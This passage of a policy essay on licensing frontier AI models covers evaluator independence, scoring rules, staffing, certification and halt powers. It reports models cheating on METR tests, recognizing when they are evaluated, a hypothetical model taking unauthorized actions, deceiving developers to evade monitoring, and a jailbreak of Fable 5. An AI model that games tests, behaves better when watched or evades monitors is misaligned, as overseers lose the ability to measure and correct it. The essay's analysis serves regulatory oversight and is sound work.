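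The weakness is that the company remains in charge. As AP points out, AI companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator that expects to be dropped after a harsh finding has much the same problem as a verifier that expects to lose a client. The pledges also bind only the companies that made them.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest US banks all year. The examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. They can still become too sympathetic to the people they see every day, so the agency rotates the examiners who lead the teams. A law could do the same for AI by giving evaluators a right of access to AI companies, forbidding a company to remove them without the regulator's consent, and requiring them to move to another company every few years.

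### When a true result misleads

An honest checker can still reach the wrong conclusion. The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

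A model cheats on a test when it gets the passing mark without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The highest figure, which counts those attempts as successes, is about 24 times the lowest, which counts them as failures. If the law required a license at 40 hours, the same tests could put the model far below the threshold or far above it. METR had said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are especially uncertain.

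A regulator should therefore set the scoring rule before the tests begin and ask for the results under the other rules too. It should treat the cheating as a separate finding, because a model that breaks into the scoring program has failed at the task but has shown that it can break into a program and will do so without being asked.

Testers have to read what the model did at each step, because the final score may not show mistakes made along the way. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may look correct even though the agent made a huge mistake in an earlier step.

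A test can also underestimate a model if the testers use it badly. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*, and it depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

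The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models fairly, which suits a competition. A licensing regulator needs to know what a determined attacker could do with the model, so the higher score would be the better guide. These puzzles aren't dangerous, but the same gap between scores could appear in a hacking test. Testers would need the developer's best tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. They should still leave a margin for error, because attackers may have months after release to find a better harness.

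Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated checks. That figure excludes any suspicions the model didn't state. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at recognizing tests.

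Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 4% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes three-quarters of the tests. The testers will measure a rate of 1% (a quarter of 4%). If the regulator allows up to 2%, the model passes, even though its true rate is double the limit. The testers can't correct the figure, because they don't know how many tests the model recognized.

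Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real use, with personal details removed. Evaluators embedded in the company have an advantage because they can also study the model's ordinary work there, where there is no test to recognize.

Keeping test questions secret also reduces the chance that a model saw them during training. Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions without gaining the general ability, so it kept its chemistry questions out of circulation. Leading models answered about 67% correctly. They also answered most of the questions that they had themselves identified as potentially dangerous. The testers could discover this only by looking at how the models classified each question as well as at their scores.

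### How many reviewers a regulator needs

All this takes people, and the number depends on how many reviews are open at once:

open reviews = covered releases per month × months per review

If developers release nine covered models a month, nine reviews will be open at any time if each takes 30 days, and eighteen if each takes 60.

A regulator could reasonably plan for nine models a month. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and a separate Cyber version, and announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. These three American companies account for seven models, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi brings the total to eight. Some of the smaller models might fall below a compute threshold, but the count leaves out other developers and major updates.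 One month is also a small sample.

Fable 5.1, the two Flash models and Astra all came out between September 1 and 3. If each release had required a 30-day review beforehand, all seven American models would have been under review on September 1. A regulator that had planned for a steady flow would have had to delay some of them or rush the reviews.

If each review needs six full-time staff with expertise in hacking, biology, chemistry, the security of model weights and the behavior of AI agents, nine reviews open at once would need 54 people and eighteen would need 108. At $250,000 per person, including benefits and overhead, staff would cost $13.5 million or $27 million a year, excluding computing.

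CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to AP. In May, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put the center's operating budget at $15 million and considered even that too little for its tasks. The table shows how many reviewers each budget could cover if spent on nothing else.

| Yearly budget | Reviewers | Six-person reviews open at once |
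|---|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISSI, according to AP) | 40 | 6 |
| $15 million (CAISSI, according to IFP) | 60 | 10 |
| About $80 million (UK institute, from AP's comparison) | 320 | 53 |
| $100 million (proposed for CAISSI in June) | 400 | 66 |

These are upper limits, because a testing body also needs managers, computers and researchers to invent new tests. The UK institute has said it has more than 100 technical staff, far fewer than 320. A hundred people doing nothing else could handle 16 reviews at once, which is enough for nine releases a month if each review takes 30 days but slightly too few if each takes 60. The British government announced another £120 million for the institute in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

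With only six teams, a US regulator would finish six 30-day reviews a month while nine applications arrived. The backlog would grow by three a month and reach 36 after a year, and by then a new applicant would wait six months for its review to begin. Under default approval, the regulator would instead let a third of the models through without a proper review.

The $100 million comes from an amendment that Obernolte offered to his own bill and then withdrew. According to FedScoop, he said nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. That is true of voluntary testing, because nobody knows how many developers will volunteer. A licensing law would make the workload easier to predict, since every covered developer would have to apply.

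Developers could pay for the reviews. Drug makers' fees already fund much of the FDA's work on new drugs, and the money goes to the agency whether or not it approves the drug. At nine applications a month, a fee of $1 million each would raise $108 million a year. Congress could reduce the fee for small companies.

Hiring reviewers would be harder than raising the money. Ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000, and frontier companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Some reviewers would also need clearances, which can take months. If every review needs a biosecurity expert for half of each week, nine open reviews need five experts and eighteen need nine. A regulator with 400 employees but only two biosecurity experts could run only four full reviews at a time. It could borrow specialists from the Energy Department's laboratories, or reserve biosecurity experts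 for models that show signs of dangerous biological abilities in initial tests.

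## Turning disclosures into conditions for release

Once the testers and verifiers have finished, the regulator uses their evidence to decide whether to approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. Conditional approval will probably be the most common outcome, because few frontier models will look either harmless or too dangerous to release under any conditions.

A hypothetical company, Larch, has a new model that does office and programming work on a computer without supervision. Government testers give the model 122 tasks. In 10 of them it does something nobody authorized, such as opening a colleague's private files or connecting to a computer outside the test. The regulator needs a procedure for using that result to decide on a license, and a rule for how good a result has to be.

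### A procedure borrowed from aviation

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. A developer that plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations applies for a *training authorization*. The application describes the model, its data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. The developer must also predict the model's test scores at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. It has good reason to be accurate, because predicting too low could lead to a pause in training, and predicting too high would oblige it to pay for protection it doesn't need.

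A board of officials and independent experts checks the application before training begins. Over the following months, the developer tests saved copies of the unfinished model and compares the scores with its predictions. If the model is improving much faster than expected, the board can demand better security or stop the training.

Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer agree on a *certification basis*, a list of requirements for the finished model, and on a plan that matches each requirement with experiments. Aviation requirements are specific. For example, the emergency lights on an airliner must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, which an inspector can check with a stopwatch. If a design has unusual features, the FAA adds *special conditions*. It added 32 for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft.

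Agreeing on the list during training saves time. Larch would also learn, early enough to make changes, what rate of unauthorized actions the regulator will accept.

When training ends, the developer runs the experiments and explains how the results meet each requirement. The regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without saying in advance which ones. It then makes a *compliance finding* on each requirement. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat many of the experiments, or ask permission to release it more narrowly.

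A developer in a hurry will often prefer a narrower release. The regulator sets the terms of that release in a *deployment card*, which lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. A second document imposes continuing duties, including regular tests with the latest methods, incident reports and inspections. The license would not need regular renewal.

*Certified Safe* uses aviation as its model partly because of its safety record: only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of the 737 MAX, a design the FAA had certified. The FAA's certification procedure is still a good one to copy, but it can fail when the regulator doesn't fully understand an aircraft's new software, and a regulator would have the same problem with every frontier model.

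### Five difficulties, and what has changed since 2024

*Certified Safe* identifies five difficulties that could defeat the plan unless researchers and officials do much more work on them.

A developer might use a model without permission, especially inside the company, or get one model certified and sell another. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million vehicles, whose emissions fell during laboratory tests and rose again on the road. Regulators learned the truth in 2015, when an employee told them against his supervisors' instructions. An AI regulator could catch a swapped model by recording a *hash*, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. Secret internal use is harder to catch. California and Illinois have since passed protections for some whistleblowers, as *Certified Safe* recommended. But employees can only report what they know about,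 and the Hugging Face breach showed that a company may not know what its own agents have done.

Writing a complete list of requirements is also difficult. The FAA has thousands of detailed conditions for large airliners and decades of experience behind them, while AI has very little comparable history. Governments have made some progress since 2024, but a developer still can't look up what a model must do to be fit for release, because the state disclosure laws let developers choose their own thresholds and the White House keeps its thresholds secret.

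Each requirement then needs an experiment that can show whether a model meets it. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology found that the necessary evaluation methods were still missing, and a limit in a license is useless if nobody can measure whether a model exceeds it. Models can also often detect that they are being tested.

As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models will fall below the compute threshold. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by 10²⁶ operations would drop from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The reasoning models that appeared later in 2024 made compute an even poorer guide to ability.

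Finally, the procedure could slow American developers down too much. *Certified Safe* assumed that each developer would release a new generation every year or two, so that few certifications would be open at once. But developers now release models more often, and in September 2026 three American companies released or announced seven. A regulator could reserve the full procedure for new generations and test only the differences in smaller updates. The FAA treats new versions of existing aircraft this way, but it certified the 737 MAX without knowing the full details of its new flight control software, so an AI regulator would have to make sure that it knew about every difference.

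### What 122 test runs can prove

Larch's model took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Another 122 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5% to 14.4%, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 cases out of 100. If the regulator's limit is 1%, the model has clearly failed, because even the low end of the interval is above the limit.

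A perfect score would not have shown that it met the limit. If a model misbehaves at a true rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate were 2.5%, all 122 runs would still be clean about 5% of the time. Zero failures in 122 runs would therefore show only that the rate was probably below about 2.5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the testers need about 300 clean runs, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%.

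A rule that requires a perfect score would also reject many good models. The table shows how many runs the testers need if they allow a few failures, and how often two acceptable models would pass.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
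| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A model that misbehaves half as often as the limit allows would fail the 299-run test more than three times out of four. Longer tests are fairer, and a developer needs a model well below the limit to pass reliably. The regulator must choose the number of runs beforehand, because otherwise a developer could keep asking for another attempt until it passed by chance. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure, and a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

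The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the actions could do. Suppose that in seven of Larch's ten failures the model opened files it should not have opened, and in the other three it connected to outside computers. The connections are more dangerous, but their rate is harder to measure because there are only three. Three in 122 is 2.5%, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 7.0%.

### Four ways to decide

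A regulator could set a fixed limit on risk. The FAA does this for commercial space launches: the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic releases and blast must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one in every 10,000 launches. The same limit would be impossible to apply to an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 50 people, its probability would have to be below 2 in a million, and testers would need about 1.5 million clean runs to show that, even if they could safely simulate the whole disaster. *Certified Safe* concedes that AI developers have far less data than drug and aircraft makers. Fixed limits are more useful for things that testers can count, such as unauthorized actions. The developer bears the burden of proof, so Larch would have to show that its model's rate of such actions was below 1%.

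The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels" test, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. The test counts the good a model does, but it tolerates more danger from a more profitable model. A model with $20 billion of benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected harm would be $10 billion. The people who benefit may also be different from the people at risk. The definition could still change, because Trahan had not released the full text of her rewrite by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

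Under that bill, Larch would not have to prove anything to the government before releasing its model. The Secretary of Commerce could stop the release only after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill would put an even heavier burden on the government. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape.

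Many developers' own frameworks require specific protections before the release of a model that has a particular dangerous ability. Someone first has to show that the model has the ability, and the developer then has to show that the protections work. An inconclusive test could therefore allow the release of a dangerous model with no protections. The regulator can prevent this by presuming that a model has the ability until the developer rules it out. *Certified Safe* recommends a *safety buffer*, meaning protections strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the developer expects.

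A safety case puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. Larch would have to argue that its model is safe enough for a stated use, and support each step of the argument. *Certified Safe* suggests drawing the argument as a tree, with the main conclusion at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the end of every branch. Larch might claim that unauthorized actions are rare, that a filter blocks the dangerous ones and that customers can undo the rest. The regulator could then challenge each claim separately.

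Some researchers would give each claim in a safety case a probability. If the case depends on 20 independent claims and each is 99.7% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 94% (0.997²⁰). Even when every claim is very likely to be true, there can still be about a 6% chance that at least one is false.

| Decision rule | Who has to prove what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
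|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The developer proves that the risk is below it | Refusal |
| Benefits against risks, as in the FRONTIER Act | The government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Release |
| Safeguards matched to abilities | Testers prove the ability, then the developer proves the safeguards | Release, unless the law presumes the ability |
| Safety case | The developer proves that the stated use is safe enough | Refusal |

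Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how the rule is worded, because evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive. Jayapal's charter framework would place that burden on the developers of high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A licensing regulator could combine several rules by setting fixed limits on anything testers can count, requiring safeguards for known dangerous abilities, and asking for a safety case to cover the remaining risks. It could consider benefits only in borderline cases, where they might justify a small trial release.

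### From test results to conditions

Larch's model has failed, but a narrower release might still be safe. The testers read the records of all ten failures and find that the three outside connections happened in tasks with open internet access. They also learn that Larch had not switched on its monitor, a separate program that examines each command and blocks suspicious ones. They repeat the test with the monitor on and internet access limited to approved sites. This time the model fails once in 473 runs, which is just enough to show a failure rate below 1%.

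The new result applies only to the model with those restrictions, so the license has to require them. Other conditions come from what the tests left out.

| What the regulator learned | Condition |
|---|---|
| All three outside connections happened with open internet access | The model may reach only approved sites |
| The rate fell below 1% when the monitor was on | The monitor stays on for every customer |
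| The testers tried only office and programming tasks | No control of physical equipment without further tests |
| A rate just below 1% could still cause many failures at scale | 200 named customers for the first 90 days, with records of every task |
| The result describes one version with one set of tools | A repeat test every six months and before any major new tool |

Letting customers switch the monitor off for some tasks, perhaps because it slows the model down, could put the model back over the limit. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% with the monitor on and 8% with it off. If customers switched it off for a tenth of their tasks, the overall rate would be 1.25% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8%), which exceeds the limit.

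Limited access reduces the harm while the regulator learns more. If 200 customers each run 50 tasks a day, a rate of 0.5% means 50 unauthorized actions daily, compared with 5,000 at a million tasks a day. The trial also gives much better evidence than a laboratory test. If reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 real tasks and find 40 failures, the confidence interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. The sample has to be random because the monitor's records would omit every action it failed to detect. If the rate holds, the regulator can remove the limit on customers and keep the other conditions.

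The FRONTIER Act has wording that a licensing law could borrow. Its emergency orders could restrict particular users, uses or means of access, and could depend on whether specified safeguards are present. An order would also apply to modified copies of the model unless it said otherwise, so a developer couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning the model further. But the Secretary could use these powers only against an imminent catastrophic risk, and Larch's problem is far less serious than that.

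### Astra's restricted release

OpenAI has already put similar restrictions on one of its models. On September 1, 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version that OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company said it planned to expand access and loosen the safeguards through its Daybreak program.

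Astra's release therefore combined limited access, a safeguard that stays on and a gradual expansion. It shows that a developer can sell a model while withholding its most dangerous abilities from most customers, which weakens the argument that license conditions would make a model impossible to sell. OpenAI also applied the cautious presumption described above. In August, before it had settled on the Critical level, it said it could not rule that level out and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

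However, OpenAI chose the threshold, the testers and the timetable, and it can change any of them. Under a license, it would need the regulator's consent before loosening the safeguards. The regulator could also publish the criteria for full access, so that a hospital's security team would know how to qualify. It could measure how often people got past the refusals, too. The regulator should be careful about making every detail of OpenAI's scheme compulsory for other developers, because a large company can afford arrangements that a newcomer can't. The release is also too recent to show how well the restrictions work.

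### Deadlines and default approval

Under the American AI Security Act, the bill from Gottheimer and Lawler, the National Security Agency's recommendations would generally bind the developer, but only if they arrived before the review deadline. The agency would have 30 days and could extend the review only once, to 60 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. MeriTalk reports that substantial modifications would need the same review.

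Suppose Larch submits its model under this bill. The NSA finds the ten failures on day 25, takes the extension and starts the 473-run test. If it finishes on day 58, it can recommend the monitor and the list of approved sites, and Larch has to adopt them. If it finishes on day 62 with the same evidence, Larch may already have released the model to everybody with no conditions.

Default approval prevents an understaffed or hostile agency from blocking a model forever by never deciding. It also gives Congress a reason to pay for enough reviewers, since everyone would see the results of a shortage. But it gives developers a reason to answer difficult questions slowly. The law could prevent this by pausing the deadline whenever the agency is waiting for information the developer must provide.

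The agency's incentives are also a problem. On day 59, a reviewer who hasn't finished might recommend every safeguard she can think of, because a bad recommendation would at least prevent an unrestricted release. She could recommend a safeguard no developer could implement, which would amount to refusing the release without giving reasons. The developer should get written reasons for each recommendation and a quick way to challenge it.

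Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a good point about clearances, but the NSA would look only for cyber and weapons risks. It might consider Larch's outside connections relevant and ignore the private files. Such a review can enforce only conditions that fall within the agency's area.

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The agency normally had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could begin sales. American law later abandoned this default approval.

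Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, tested that deadline. The FDA received the application in 1960 and gave it to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, restarting the 60-day clock each time, until doctors abroad discovered the harm. Thalidomide injured thousands of children in other countries. *Certified Safe* gives a figure of 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out samples for testing. The old system worked in this case because one reviewer was stubborn and the law let her restart the clock.

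In 1962 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 180 days to review each application and required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended default approval, so companies had to keep waiting if the agency missed its deadline. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, although other researchers attributed part of the decline to other causes. This history supports both sides of the argument about AI, because default approval can let a dangerous product onto the market, while a regulator that faces no consequence for delay can keep useful products from people who need them.

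A better rule for AI might be default approval with standard conditions. If the regulator missed its deadline, Larch could sell its model to 200 named customers, with every available safeguard on, while the review continued. Larch would earn some money, the regulator would still have time to finish, and either could ask a court to intervene if the review took too long. The rule should apply only to hosted models. A developer that wants to publish its model's weights should wait for the regulator's decision, because no later condition could bind people who had already downloaded them.

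### How one model's condition becomes everyone's rule

At first, only Larch's license requires the monitor. Other developers' models may have the same fault, and Larch would have good reason to complain if it were the only company that had to fix it. The regulator can extend the requirement in three steps, much as the FAA combines special conditions for one design, advice on how to meet common requirements, and general regulations.

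| Step | Whom it binds | When to use it | Likely time to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| License condition | One developer, for one model | An application reveals a new problem | Days |
| Guidance | Nobody, but a developer that follows it can expect approval | Several models have the problem | Weeks |
| General rule | Every covered developer | The problem is common and the remedy works on different models | Months |

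Suppose the regulator gives Larch's test to the next two applicants. One model takes unauthorized actions in 5% of runs and the other in 3%. A monitor fixes the first model but makes the second too slow to use, so its developer limits the model's access to files instead, which works just as well. If the regulator had immediately ordered every company to install a monitor, it would have ruled out this alternative. The regulator should therefore extend the test to all applicants quickly, but take more time before requiring the same remedy from all of them.

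The regulator then publishes guidance that describes the 473-run test, explains what counts as an unauthorized action and lists both remedies as acceptable. The FAA does this through Advisory Circulars, which tell manufacturers how they can show that they meet a rule. A developer with a better idea can still propose it. The guidance should leave out anything that would reveal Larch's trade secrets or help an attacker defeat its monitor.

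After ten or so applications, the regulator knows enough to write a general rule. It could require every model that works unsupervised to stay below 1%, and let developers decide how to do it. A rule about results is better than a rule about equipment when testers can measure the results reliably. When they can't, as with the theft of model weights, the regulator may have to require particular precautions.

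The regulator would normally have to publish its draft rules and invite comments, which takes time but can reveal mistakes. *Certified Safe* gives the example of the 2022 US export controls on computer chips. Members of the public pointed out several loopholes, and the Commerce Department cited those comments when it updated the rules a year later.

The FRONTIER Act would create part of this process without a license. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. Incident reports and verifiers' findings could therefore lead to new requirements for all large developers. But a framework describes how a company manages risk in general, and the bill doesn't clearly let the Under Secretary set a limit, such as 1%, that a model must meet before release.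 A yearly review would also be slow for a fast-moving industry, so the regulator would still need conditions and guidance for new problems.

*Certified Safe* recommends that early requirements lean toward broad principles and become more specific as the regulator gains experience. Broad principles are harder to enforce than specific rules. Larch could argue for months about whether its model "acts within its authority", but not about how many times the model failed a test. The regulator can reduce such arguments by setting a specific test for each principle in its guidance, and it can replace a test when a better one appears.

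### Rules that fit only the last failure

A regulator that builds its rules from past disclosures may prepare only for dangers it has already seen. *Certified Safe* calls this the *Lucretius problem*, after the Roman poet who observed that people take the largest thing they have seen to be the largest that exists. The 1938 drug law, passed in response to a poison that killed patients within days, required evidence of safety, but companies did not routinely test for harm to unborn children, which thalidomide caused.

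A rule can also create a new danger. After hijackers seized four aircraft on September 11, 2001, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. US rules require an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. The Germanwings aircraft had one, but the person inside could block it. AI safeguards can have similar side effects. A monitor that can read every command and stop any program would be an excellent target for a hacker who wanted those powers.

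Larch could overfit in a simpler way, by training its model to avoid the ten actions that the testers found. Suppose the model passes all 373 runs of the original tasks, then fails 6 out of 100 runs on new ones. The combined failure rate is 1.3%, which looks close to passing, but the rate on unfamiliar tasks is 6%, and customers will mostly give the model unfamiliar tasks. The regulator should therefore include new tasks in every repeat test and report their results separately.

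The regulator should also set aside some staff time for testers to try to cause harm in ways that no rule mentions. If each review has six staff, one of them could do only this. Each condition could expire after perhaps two years unless someone shows that it still prevents a real harm. Otherwise, the list of conditions would grow with every incident, and developers would spend more of their effort on old problems.

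An open-ended search is useful only if the regulator can act on what it finds. The regulator would need the power to add a special condition late in a review, even if the model had met every requirement on the agreed list. Developers would dislike this, because the list is supposed to tell them in advance what they have to do. The law could protect them by allowing late conditions only for serious harms and requiring the regulator to show that the danger is real. Larch would still have to prove that it met the published requirements.

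## Changing, suspending and withdrawing a license

A regulator approves a model on the evidence available at the time, some of which will later prove wrong or out of date. The regulator therefore needs rules for reopening a decision and several responses short of shutting the model down.

A licensing regulator can suspend a license for a broken commitment without proving that a disaster is coming. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, promised to keep its monitor on for every customer and then let some of them turn it off, that breach alone would be enough. A government with only the power to order a halt would have to show danger, which takes longer and is easier to dispute.

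Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency must give the holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before withdrawing a license, unless the holder broke the rules willfully or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The same rule would apply to an AI license unless Congress wrote a different one.

### What should reopen a license

| Event | Evidence the regulator needs | First response | When to withdraw the license |
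|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Records showing what the model did and why | Restrict the function involved | The developer cannot fix the cause |
| New capability | A second team repeats the result | Limit who can use the capability | No safeguard contains it |
| Failed safeguard | How often the attack works, and what it adds to other models | Repair by a deadline, or turn the function off | Repairs keep failing |
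| Major update | Tests comparing the old and new versions | The old version stays licensed and the new one waits | The developer releases the update anyway |
| False disclosure | What the company knew, and whether the truth would have changed the decision | Repeat the tests at the company's expense | Executives knew that the statement was false |

When a regulator decides whether to change a license after an incident, the cause matters more than the amount of damage. If Larch's model deletes a customer's records because the customer pointed it at the wrong folder, the license can stay as it is. If the monitor crashed because too many people were using it, every customer faces the same danger, and the regulator should cap the number of tasks until Larch repairs the monitor. A near miss can also justify reopening a license. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts a model deceiving its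 developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The regulator can act on weaker evidence when its response is mild. Suppose it checks a random sample of 2,000 tasks that Larch's model did for customers and finds unauthorized actions in 30 of them. That is a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 2.1%, so the model is probably over its 1% limit. This is enough evidence to stop Larch from adding customers, but the regulator should check more tasks before withdrawing the license. If it found unauthorized actions in 150 of 10,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 1.3% to 1.8%, and chance would be unlikely to explain the excess.

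New capabilities often become apparent when customers connect a model to better tools. Under the FRONTIER Act, once a verifier reported that an "emergent" capability had invalidated its earlier approval, the developer would have seven days to propose a remedy and the verifier would have seven more to judge it. The government might wait 21 days to see both the proposal and the judgment. That is a long time if the capability is breaking into computers, so a license should restrict access to it in the meantime.

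The dispute in June 2026 was about a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards and became known within days of the model's release (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026). Amodei reportedly supported giving the government power to restrict dangerous technology but thought the concern in this case was vague and based on a misunderstanding (The Regulatory Review, *Week in Review*, 2026). A measurement could have settled much of this argument. Testers could try the jailbreak on 200 dangerous requests and give the same requests to a competitor's model. If the jailbreak worked on 3 requests and the competitor's model answered those 3 anyway, Anthropic could have a month to fix it. If it worked on 150 that no other model would answer, the regulator should have the affected function turned off that day.

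If a software bug produced a wrong score, the developer can correct the score and repeat the test. But if managers hid a bad result, the regulator should act against the company as well as the model. The same people probably wrote the company's other applications, so the regulator has reason to doubt those too. It should stop approving the company's new models until someone outside the company has repeated the important tests.

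### The halt powers on offer

The table compares four proposed US halt powers with the powers of the European Commission.

| Proposal or law | Trigger | Who decides | Speed and duration | Maximum penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Takes effect on delivery; up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for willful violations | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court after a final order |
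| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | As soon as practicable; no end date | $20 million a day | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | Model judged unsafe | Undecided | Undecided | Not public | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of large-scale harm | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Depends on the court | Not public | Not public |
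| EU AI Act | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No fixed period | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU courts |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. Suppose Commerce delivers a provisional order to Larch. Larch has 10 days to request a hearing, and if it waits until day 10, Commerce has until day 40 to decide. The order lapses on day 45 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires written findings. Every order must state the conditions for ending it. Larch can also ask Commerce at any time to lift the order, and Commerce must answer within 14 days.

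At the hearing, Commerce would have to prove its case and show Larch the information behind it. This is a great improvement on the June letter. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. If Commerce had used this power in June and withdrawn the order after 18 days, a judge would probably never have examined its evidence. The public might not have seen the order either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, but Congress would have received a copy within three days.

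The bill's ban on using other powers against imminent catastrophic risks might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because Commerce could argue that its concern is foreign espionage.

The penalties would not be effective without the prison term. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay a $10 million daily fine and keep selling. Its executives would be much less willing to risk ten years in prison.

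The AI Kill Switch Act would let the department act over much less serious conduct, but only after an incident had happened. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, a covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. It also includes a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Larch's model arguably did that when it opened private files, so the department could issue an order over something quite minor, although the order would have to be proportionate. The department could not act just because testers had found that a model could shut down a power grid.

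The developer would have 15 days to report an incident to the department, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. After an emergency order, it would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, so it would reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. However, the order would have no expiry date that would force the government to review it.

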